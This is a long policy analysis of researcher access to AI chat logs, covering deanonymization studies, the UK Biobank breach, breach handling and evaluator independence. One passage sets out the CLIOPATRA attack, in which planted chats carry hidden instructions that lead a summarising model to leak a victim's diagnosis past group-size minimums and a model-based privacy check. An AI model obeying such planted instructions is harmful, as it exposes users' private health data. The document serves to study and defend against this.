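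Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a larger test on people whose identities they already knew. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of them, for $1 to $4 each. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to their own profile isn't trying to hide. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from Anthropic's interviews, but nobody could confirm those matches for certain.

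There is less evidence on chatbot conversations. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent correctly named one member of a group of no more than 12 people by combining clues in their masked ChatGPT logs about place, employer, research topic and career dates. This shows that people can be identified from masked logs, but one case in such a small group is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

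Removing obvious personal details may not protect users much. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million chatbot messages. They removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender or country, then asked a model to guess these from the rest. The model was often wrong. It took half the women for men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The correct guesses still exposed some users, and others could be harmed by false conclusions about them.

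These experiments used long interviews, posting histories or conversations, which contain far more clues than a table of counts. They are a strong argument against releasing conversations even with the names removed, and they support the committee's decision to refuse quotations in the example study. They also show why the team must be careful with its invented examples, since one that changes a user's name and city but keeps an unusual job, a rare illness and the date of a house fire could still identify that user. The team should combine features from several conversations and replace any detail that isn't needed to make the point.

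A checker could give the finished example to an AI agent with web search and see whether it can identify anyone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to software that removes personal details, testing whether someone could still identify the person rather than how many names the software removed. The checker should use only text that is otherwise ready to publish, because the agent's searches would reveal the text's contents to the search engine.

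### Imperial College London's audit

Anthropic hired the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test the results of its pilot. It gave the lab the descriptions and counts it planned to publish, and a document setting out the privacy harms it wanted to prevent. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available if needed.

The lab identified no users and found no breach of Anthropic's rules. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the description kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since the project has many unrelated users. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions, and try the lab's method on future releases.

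The budget was probably large enough, since $1,000 would pay for at least 250 attempts to identify someone at the prices in the experiments on interviews and forum users. The testers had only descriptions of groups to work from, so their failure is good evidence that those descriptions contain few clues to individuals' identities.

The test is weaker evidence about how many users a more determined attacker could find. The only public account of it comes from Anthropic, which also wrote the rules. The lab had no known targets, so nobody can say how close it came to finding anyone. A better test would recruit volunteers whose conversations were in the sample and ask the testers to find them. If they found none of 100 volunteers, the share of similar people they could find would probably be below about 3%.

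### Planted conversations

The audit also left out attackers who plant conversations of their own. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built such an attack and tested it on a local copy of Anthropic's system. Suppose the attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their diagnosis:

1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions these facts, so that the system will group it with the victim's.
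2. The chat also contains hidden instructions telling the model that writes the descriptions to include the diagnosis.
3. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 copies. The group is then large enough to appear only if a real conversation joins it.
4. The attacker reads the published descriptions and looks for the one that matches.

The minimum count then fails to protect the victim, because 49 of the 50 members are fake. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on 100 invented medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. With Claude models running the system, the attack found the diagnosis in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. When the attacker answered only if a description matched, it answered for 17% of the chats and was right every time.

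The attack's success rate fell as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded for only 2% of chats, but its answers were still always right. The attacker can therefore trust any answer the attack gives. This matters because, under the EDPB's draft, a method that guesses one person's salary correctly doesn't fail the inference test if the attacker can't tell which guess was right.

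The attack extracted a diagnosis from 163 groups across four families of models, and the system's built-in privacy check, in which a model rates each description from 1 to 5, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, often with the explanation that they contained no names or addresses. *Urania* did better, even with ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting. The attacker's answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. One of the three researchers works at Google, which developed *Urania*, but the test of Anthropic's privacy check doesn't depend on the comparison with *Urania*.

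Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but too difficult to be worthwhile, because the company publishes the sampling dates only after a study, the planted chats would have to survive random sampling, and staff read every description. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. They also wrote a version of the attack that hides the diagnosis in an innocent-looking description of a request for help with a paper on covid-19 and the diagnosed disease.

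Random sampling is the best part of Anthropic's defence. Suppose a company samples 250,000 conversations out of 250 million. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's chat would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, so planting chats is a poor way to attack a particular person. The example study has no such protection if the company searches every permitted conversation, so it should count conversations in a random sample when it has enough data.

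The company should also use fixed categories for the count, so that a model can't write out somebody's diagnosis. An attacker could still create 99 fake users to get one real person past a minimum of 100, then subtract the fakes. Differential privacy would protect against that by adding enough noise to the count to hide the real person. A privacy researcher's blog, *Ted is writing things*, accepts that not every system needs differential privacy, but says people who do without it should explain why. It is reasonable to expect that explanation from any company that publishes its results.

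### What Anthropic removed from the pilot

Checkers at an AI company also look for results that could help people misuse the model. Anthropic altered or removed some descriptions before the three research groups received them.

| Study | Share of groups of conversations affected | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

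The Oxford figures exclude the question that Anthropic withdrew because of its wording. In all three studies, the affected groups were larger than average. Stanford's were more than twice the average size (4.28 / 1.9 ≈ 2.3), so the share of groups alone would understate how much the researchers lost.

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says it shared most of the results about misuse, such as a group of people asking for help with a forbidden activity. It withheld descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, and gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

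This is a reasonable limit for public data, and the shares are small. But researchers who study how safeguards fail would lose the results they need. A company could let approved researchers see the full descriptions inside a controlled environment and remove the dangerous details only from what those researchers publish. Researchers could then at least object to a particular change, which is hard to do without having seen the original.

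### Trained models as results

A team may also want to take out a model it has trained, so that others can use it or check its work. The file may contain some of the training records, even though it looks like a list of numbers. Some methods store records outright. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training examples and compares each new case with them. Large language models can memorise passages and repeat them. Ntumba's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* reports research at Imperial showing that this happens even after developers remove exact duplicates from the training data.

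The example team's probe is much simpler, but it isn't automatically safe. If training starts with all the probe's weights at zero and uses the standard method, the finished list of weights is

w = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ

where each h is the list of activations from one training example and each c is a number set by training. With only one example, w is a multiple of that example's activations, and someone with access to the chatbot's model might recover some of the text. With thousands of examples, the sum mixes them together and is much harder to take apart. Since the team trains its probe on invented and donated chats, real users' conversations aren't at risk, but donors' might be.

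The NIH treats generative models trained on its controlled-access genetic data as derivatives of that data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) allows researchers to share such a model, including its parameters, only with collaborators whom the NIH has also approved, and bars them from keeping it after the project closes. The NIH says these rules are temporary until it issues further guidance.

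UK Biobank is more permissive. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers give a trained model to others unless the model could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Researchers must also return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved projects.

The weakness of UK Biobank's rule is that the researcher who decides whether a model is safe also wants to share it and may not know how to test it. UK Biobank's own oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt trained models to reproduce participants' data, and asked for a faster review of the problem. The NIH's rule is safer, but it treats all models the same, whether they have memorised nothing or a great deal, and it prevents other scientists from seeing the models to check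 them.

An AI company could start from the NIH's rule and allow exceptions after a test. The team would add some invented secrets to the training data, such as a made-up phone number, and someone else would try to extract them from the trained model. If that person succeeded, the model would stay on the company's servers. Otherwise, the committee could consider releasing it, bearing in mind that a better attack might succeed later. The example team's probe doesn't need this test as long as it stays on the company's servers, where other approved researchers could run it.

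### The cost of checking

UK Biobank had no output check when its data went on sale in April 2026. It estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 275 of its researchers, and decided to buy an automated system in two parts. The first part, which it expected to have in place by October or November 2026, holds files until they are approved. The second, due between April and June 2027, is an AI "decision engine" that judges the files.

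An AI company would start with far fewer researchers. If it ran 100 studies a year, each with 20 releases, and two checkers each spent an hour on every release, checking would take 4,000 hours a year, or the work of about two and a half full-time staff. The company could reduce the checking time by asking teams to release a few final tables instead of every draft.

Software should do the arithmetic, since it can compare a new count with thousands of old ones without fatigue. The results from *CLIOPATRA* suggest that a model should not be left to judge wording, although UK Biobank's software will mostly handle files of a different kind. A person who knows the subject well enough to notice an unusual detail should read every description and invented example. For the example study, the checker should have read some of the conversations, because nobody else would recognise a phrase that came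 from one of them.

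## Enforcing the rules and handling a breach

In February 2026, UK Biobank began looking for a supplier for its output-checking system. It had not yet chosen one on 14 April, when an anonymous researcher emailed to say that participants' records were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

### The April 2026 breach

UK Biobank (2026) reports that its staff checked more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer the records of individual participants, and the seller of one of these claimed it covered all 500,000.

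Analysts traced the listings by comparing the sellers' screenshots and samples with UK Biobank's files. The codes that stand for participants differ between projects, so analysts can identify the project from a screenshot alone. They traced one listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done the same. The third listing remains unexplained. The codes in its screenshot belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset connected with the listing had gone to a different project, led from Shanghai.

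The sellers got the records out through a gap in the platform's controls. Since August 2024, UK Biobank had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need their results to write papers. So anyone could alter a table of participants' records, save it as a new file and download it as a "result". The rules forbade this, but nobody inspected the files.

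| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 April | The tip arrives, and staff open an incident within an hour. |
| 15 April | The chief executive, Rory Collins, learns of it in the afternoon. |
| 17 April | UK Biobank has written to three Chinese institutions and notifies the UK's data protection regulator. |
| 20 April | UK Biobank asks the government for help, and Alibaba removes the listings soon afterwards. |
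| 21 April | The full board learns of the breach. |
| 23 April | A minister tells Parliament, and UK Biobank closes its platform to all researchers. |
| 28 April to 7 May | UK Biobank emails about 313,000 participants and posts letters to about 112,000. |
| 4 June | UK Biobank publishes its oversight committee's report. |

The platform stayed open for nine days after the tip, although any of its users could have exploited the same gap. Participants waited even longer to hear from UK Biobank directly. Many first heard the news after the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026), and the committee found that this delay upset people more than anything else. UK Biobank had never tested its email system at that scale, so it sent the messages over four days.

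UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But its contractor obtained an extract from one seller, so at least one seller could supply the data. UK Biobank also can't independently check most of what the hospitals told it.

The closure stopped thousands of honest projects and ended analyses that were still running. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that work had "ground to a halt" for PhD students and others. UK Biobank has paused new data releases until the first half of 2027.

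The oversight committee made nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank has accepted. Staff should report an incident to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours, and UK Biobank should be able to contact every participant on the same day. It should commission an outside review of its security and research into re-identification, set up its own security team, and re-examine how it grants access and punishes misuse. It should also have downloaded copies deleted, audit the deletions, and prevent participants' records from leaving the platform. The board should reconsider how much risk it will accept.

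These are sensible changes, but the committee was partly judging its own members' work. It included the chairs of the access and ethics committees, and its secretary was the lawyer who had helped manage the response.

UK Biobank planned to readmit researchers in phases from September. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: confirmation from outside experts that the platform was secure, approval from the public bodies that supply health records, and proof that each project and institution was up to date with its obligations. At first, researchers would not be able to download anything. Collins promised manual checks, with limited capacity, until the automated system was ready, and extended every project by six months.

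The platform did not reopen in September. According to Caixin, Collins announced on 22 October that a security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health-data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice published on 26 November, invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening". It gives no date for their return, but its wording suggests that the reopening had begun or was close.

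### Twelve years of downloads

Closing the platform did not affect the copies researchers already had. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' records under a contract that required them to delete the files when their project ended. According to UK Biobank, about 700 institutions with expired contracts have not confirmed that they deleted the files. About 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold copies in April 2026, and the last of them can do so until April 2027.

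Some of the 700 have probably deleted the data and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank can't tell which. Its contract allows audits, and the committee wants it to use them where the risk is highest. An auditor can find a copy that somebody kept, but can't prove that nobody made another. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* likewise says that people can duplicate and combine downloaded data where no custodian can monitor them.

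UK Biobank records also leaked by accident through GitHub. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and a researcher who uploads a whole project folder may include the data. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year. UK Biobank looks for these files and tries to have them removed, but anyone could have copied them first.

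The government named Yale University in Parliament as another institution that had broken the rules. medConfidential says the case was discovered because students on a 2024 course had posted their work on GitHub, and complains that the oversight report left it out. UK Biobank said it had sanctioned Yale over a previous failure, but medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* found no project on the public list obviously closed for breaking the rules. UK Biobank may have imposed a penalty privately, which would have done little to deter anyone else.

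### The argument over re-identification

UK Biobank's main defence is that in 14 years it has learned of no participant being identified without their active help. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* told participants in March that there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". UK Biobank removes names, exact dates of birth, rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes. It also points out that someone with a participant's genetic sequence would need a second, named sequence to match it to.

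On the day the tip arrived, Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, accused the biobank of playing down the danger. Rocher says the Guardian showed that two data points can be enough to find a participant in leaked data. UK Biobank replies, correctly, that this participant cooperated, but a relative or colleague might know two such facts without the participant's help.

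The European's *UK Biobank and the great British data gamble* reports that the records for sale gave participants' month and year of birth and the dates they attended an assessment centre. Someone who posted online about their visit could be easy to identify from them. medConfidential adds that some members of the House of Lords have said in debate that they are participants, and that some have unusual medical histories described on Wikipedia.

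The absence of known re-identification cases is weak evidence of safety. Someone who looked up a neighbour in the data would have no reason to tell UK Biobank, and UK Biobank had failed to notice its data on a public marketplace. An AI company should not rely on the absence of known cases at all, because conversations are almost entirely free text, which UK Biobank removes.

### What each control did

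The contract gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals and demand that they delete the data, but it couldn't stop anyone from taking it. Training couldn't prevent that either. Registered researchers had to complete training before using the platform, but the two people who borrowed accounts weren't registered and may never have taken it.

Identity checks failed because UK Biobank had vetted the account owners, but other people were using the accounts. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication in response to its platform provider's alerts about suspicious activity. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. It helps against stolen passwords, but an account owner who willingly shares a password with a colleague can share the code too.

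The technical limits worked where they were strict. Researchers have never been able to download the whole-genome sequence files, and the 2024 block covered the other files that UK Biobank supplied. The block failed only for files that researchers had made themselves. *Trust without safeguards*, a commentary on BMJ Group's website, argues that British data services have known for over two decades that someone independent must check results before release. UK Biobank says suitable platforms didn't exist in 2012. That explains the early downloads, but not why the platform UK Biobank opened to all researchers in 2021 still had no output check five years later.

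Monitoring failed in this case. UK Biobank's platform provider looked for unusual downloads and a contractor searched the internet and the dark web, but neither raised the alarm. The independent expert who advised the oversight committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the email. UK Biobank began reviewing the provider's old activity logs, which may be incomplete, according to the oversight report. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that audit logs must be linked to institutions' responsibility for what happens to the data, since a record of misuse achieves little if nobody is held accountable for it.

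UK Biobank's sanctions were severe but uneven. It banned the Second Xiangya Hospital, but the university that the hospital belongs to kept its own projects. It also banned the two hospitals connected with the unexplained listing before finishing its investigation, and may reconsider those bans. The regulator's criminal investigators are examining whether a third party broke data protection law.

### A procedure for an AI company

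*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* quotes a letter to Nature which points out that secure platforms can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for real-time auditing and proportionate sanctions. An AI company should therefore assume that somebody will eventually misuse an account, and limit how much data that person can take.

Each researcher should have a named account tied to a physical security key and one registered computer. The company should also make it easy to add a colleague, ideally within two working days, because researchers are more likely to share an account if getting a new one takes weeks.

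The company should log every conversation a researcher opens, every search and every request to release a file. It should store the logs where neither researchers nor the platform's supplier can change them. Anyone who reads the logs can see what a critic of the company is investigating, so only security staff should have access to them, not product or publicity staff.

Limits on reading speed would catch some misuse automatically. The example team expects to read 12 conversations an hour, at five minutes each. The software could lock an account that opens 30 in an hour or 100 in a day. Someone who photographed a conversation every 10 seconds could copy all 1,800 in the study's second stage in five hours if there were no limit, but would need 18 days under the daily limit.

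Access should expire automatically when a project ends, when a researcher leaves the institution, or after 30 days without a login. This works only because the data stay on the company's system. UK Biobank had to ask hundreds of institutions to delete their copies, whereas the company could close the workspace.

Penalties should reach the institution as well as the researcher, because the institution decides how closely to supervise its staff. One possible scale is:

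| Breach | Penalty for the person | Penalty for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Late report or expired training | Access pauses until they complete it | The project pauses after 30 days |
| Accidental disclosure, reported within 24 hours | A warning and more training | It must find and delete the copies |
| Lending an account, or hiding an accident | A two-year ban | It can't start new projects until it shows what it has changed |
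| Deliberately taking records, or trying to identify a user | A permanent ban and a report to the authorities | All its projects stop until it passes an outside audit, and it pays for notifying users |

Breaches that are reported promptly carry a lighter penalty because the company needs to hear about accidents while it can still limit the damage. Stopping all of an institution's projects would hurt researchers who did nothing wrong, so the company should reserve this for deliberate misuse and let unaffected teams return as soon as the audit clears them. It should publish every penalty above a warning, naming the institution but not students or junior employees.

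To suspend one project without stopping the others, the company needs to give each project its own workspace, encryption keys and codes for users. Separate workspaces wouldn't have been enough for UK Biobank, because every project had the same gap. Turning off downloads alone could have closed it while letting most researchers continue working, and UK Biobank chose much the same arrangement for the first phase of its reopening. Before an AI company admits any researchers, it should be able both to suspend a single project and to turn off downloads across all of them.

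Security staff should be able to suspend a project immediately. Because a company could use this power to obstruct a critic, the suspension should end after 72 hours unless the access committee confirms it.

The company should write its breach notices to users in advance and test that it can send them all in one day. Under the GDPR, it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. With complete logs, it can contact only the users whose chats somebody opened, instead of alarming everyone who agreed to research.

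### A lent account in the example study

Suppose one member of the example team falls behind with labelling and lends a graduate student a registered laptop and security key. The student starts photographing conversations on the screen in order to finish the work at home.

| Time since login | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours (Tuesday, 9:00) | The student logs in and begins taking photographs. |
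| 20 minutes | The student opens a 30th conversation. The software locks the account and alerts the security officer on duty. |
| 1 hour | The researcher doesn't answer the phone. The officer suspends the whole project and preserves its logs. All other studies continue. |
| 2 hours | The logs show that the student opened 30 conversations from 28 users and released no files. The officer calls the university's named contact. |
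| 4 hours | The researcher admits lending the account. The university finds 25 photographs on the student's phone and copies in an online backup. |
| 6 hours | University staff record which conversations the photographs show, then delete both sets. The access committee and the company's board receive a first report. |
| 8 hours | The company notifies the regulator. A clinician checks the message to users. |
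| 25 hours (Wednesday, 10:00) | The company contacts the 28 users, after opening a helpline. |
| 50 hours (Thursday, 11:00) | The committee bans the researcher for two years and lets the other two members resume. The university can't start new projects until it explains what it will change. |

The student saw 30 of the 1,800 conversations. The university can delete the copies it finds, but nobody can prove that the student didn't send one to a friend.

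A breach notice that mentions "your conversation showing signs of delusion" could appear on a locked phone, where a partner or employer could read it. It could also frighten someone who already believes strangers are watching them, especially since a stranger has read their chat. In its first message, the company should tell users only that someone without permission saw chats they had shared for research. After logging in, users could see which chats were read, learn what the study was about and speak to a trained person. The company shouldn't hide the subject from anyone who asks.

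The suspension costs the team two days, and it loses one of its readers, so the committee should extend its deadline.

A more patient student would have been much harder to catch. Reading 12 conversations an hour, the student would look like an ordinary reader and could see 72 in a six-hour day without reaching either limit. The company could at least make the copies traceable by varying the wording between accounts. It already replaces names with general descriptions, so it could show one reader "a neighbour" and another "someone next door". Varying two descriptions this way produces four combinations, enough to tell the team's three accounts apart if a photograph appears online.

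Someone would still have to find the photograph and report it. UK Biobank learned of its breach from a stranger's email, so an AI company should publish an address for anonymous reports in several languages and have someone on duty at all hours to read them.

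## Keeping decisions independent of the company

UK Biobank benefits when researchers use its data, because published papers help it win volunteers and funding. If a study finds that a popular drug causes strokes, the harm falls on the drug's maker rather than on UK Biobank. But an AI company that opens its logs invites people to study its own product, and a bad result could drive away customers or help someone sue it. Large sums are at stake, since Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings.

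The two kinds of custodian are therefore likely to make opposite mistakes. A biobank is tempted to approve too many projects, as medConfidential accuses UK Biobank of doing. An AI company is tempted to approve too few, or only those that are harmless to it, and a committee it appoints may not prevent this. The company can influence a study at five points: choosing the researchers, deciding which questions they may ask, removing parts of the results, paying for the work, and controlling what they publish.

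### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic says it chose Stanford, Oxford and METR because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to test a new system, but those criteria would have ruled out a critic with no contacts at the company.

The partners wrote their own questions. Anthropic helped with the wording but says it didn't steer them towards flattering findings. The partners could let outsiders check this by publishing their original proposals beside the final questions.

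Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which results to share. Its members are researchers who want such studies to succeed, so they were a better choice than the legal or publicity staff, but they are still Anthropic employees. Anthropic published exactly the data the partners received, so anyone can re-analyse it, but nobody outside the company can judge the results Anthropic removed or altered beforehand.

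Anthropic also paid for the runs on its system. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, a run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120, though the pilot's runs probably cost more because they used long lists of questions. A university could easily afford that, but it would still need Anthropic's permission to run a second study.

Before publication, Anthropic could review the write-ups only for users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient. Stanford reported friction in nearly half of conversations, which is good evidence that at least one partner had this freedom.

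Two of the four grounds, confidentiality and accuracy, could still cause trouble. A company can call almost anything confidential, and a disagreement about accuracy can turn into one about whether a finding is fair. Anthropic reports using the accuracy ground only to correct descriptions of its tool. A future contract could let the company publish a reply to a claim it thinks is wrong, but not block the claim from being published.

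Anthropic describes no outside body that could settle a disagreement with a partner. The pilot's independence depended on the company's restraint, and its research topics made restraint fairly easy. Restraint would be harder in the example study, because a finding that a chatbot encourages delusions could become evidence in a lawsuit. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harms linked to chatbots.

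### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI kept a much wider right over the August inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of METR's work. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented.

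The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The statement is useful because it lets readers know whether evidence is missing, but they can't tell whether that evidence would make the company look better or worse.

A footnote in the report is more troubling. The investigators knew that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and METR says this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators admit this so plainly, but anyone who hopes to be invited back is under the same pressure and may leave things out before the company asks for any redactions. OpenAI could also have invited nobody. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which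 covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

OpenAI's reviewers have also had smaller pieces of material removed. METR (2025) reviewed the company's method for testing the dangers of gpt-oss, a model with openly available weights. Its write-up originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers unreleased drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence about whether the company acts on advice.

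### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

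Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

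Anthropic's rule gives the least freedom to the evaluators least used to the company's way of thinking. New firms do make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct their errors without having to approve their conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms that the non-profit research lab accepted in November. The lab is due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier arrangements.

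| Point of control | Anthropic's usage-data pilot | OpenAI's August inquiry | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Anthropic chose groups it already knew | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI approves each member of staff |
| Questions | Partners wrote them, and Anthropic checked for legal risk | The two sides agreed on seven, and OpenAI set the dates | Transluce studies OpenAI's alignment tests and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse |
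| Redaction | Four grounds | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | OpenAI can ask for cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | Anthropic paid for computing | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |
| Publication | Partners may publish inconvenient findings | METR published after redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results about internal-only models |

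The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. An internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell the public.

However, Transluce can publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI, in which Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Every access contract should include this right, which would hardly burden an honest company.

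OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

### The companies' case

AI companies have legitimate reasons to want control. For example, evaluators might take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that one proposal would stop people from working inside two companies at once. Companies also need time to fix a weakness before a report describes it. Constantin notes that OpenAI includes this in its principles for outside assessors.

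Outside studies also take up staff time, and the company remains legally responsible for its users' data even if someone else chooses the researchers. If the committee approves a careless team, the regulator will still ask the company to explain.

Evaluators are not always neutral either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. Others worry that evaluators are too close to the companies, because the two groups often share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter.

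These are good reasons to let a company ask for redactions, delay publication while it fixes a weakness, and limit how many studies it supports at once, but not to let it choose its own critics or rule on its own objections. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms.

### Two experiments at Facebook

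In April 2018, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched Social Science One, a partnership with Facebook that divided academics into two groups. One group signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook held and helped decide what to release, but gave up the right to publish about what it had seen. The other group applied for the data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the research.

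This left the company with little control over admission, payment and publication, but Facebook still had to supply the data. It released the main dataset only in February 2020, after the funders had threatened to withdraw. Facebook blamed the delay on privacy problems, and it added statistical noise to protect users. In September 2021, it admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it hadn't been able to infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published, and without that report the mistake might have lasted much longer.

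Meta, then called Facebook, worked with 17 outside academics on research into the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data on individual users. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One found that switching users from the company's algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months had no significant effect on political polarisation.

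Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In Science, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the project was not a model for future collaborations because it had "independence by permission". Meta had decided whether the project would happen, and the academics depended on its staff to explain what data existed.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, also writing in Science, criticized the experiment for comparing the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed around the election to reduce misinformation. An AI company could cause the same problem by tightening its chatbot's safeguards while researchers are sampling conversations. The example team should ask for a dated list of every change to the model, its system prompt and its filters during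 the sampling period.

### Who should decide

The easiest option is a company committee with a majority of outside members. It could start within weeks, and its members could ask engineers directly what is possible. But the company would appoint the members and set their budget. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version at Meta, whose Oversight Board hears appeals about the removal of users' posts. Separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, to cover six years, but the board will need more money from Meta to continue after that.

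An independent intermediary would take more decisions away from the company. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted one in 2024, and Kalkar and colleagues explain how it could work. They are writing about audits by independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements, but much of their plan would suit research access:

1. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified.
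2. A separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from AI companies, then chooses and pays the evaluator for each job.
3. The evaluator writes down in advance what it wants to find out and what information it needs.
4. A company that objects must offer an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

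An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

Kalkar and colleagues separate payment from selection because of what happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. AI companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. METR and Transluce refuse payment, but this removes only part of the pressure to please the companies, because they still need the companies to give them access.

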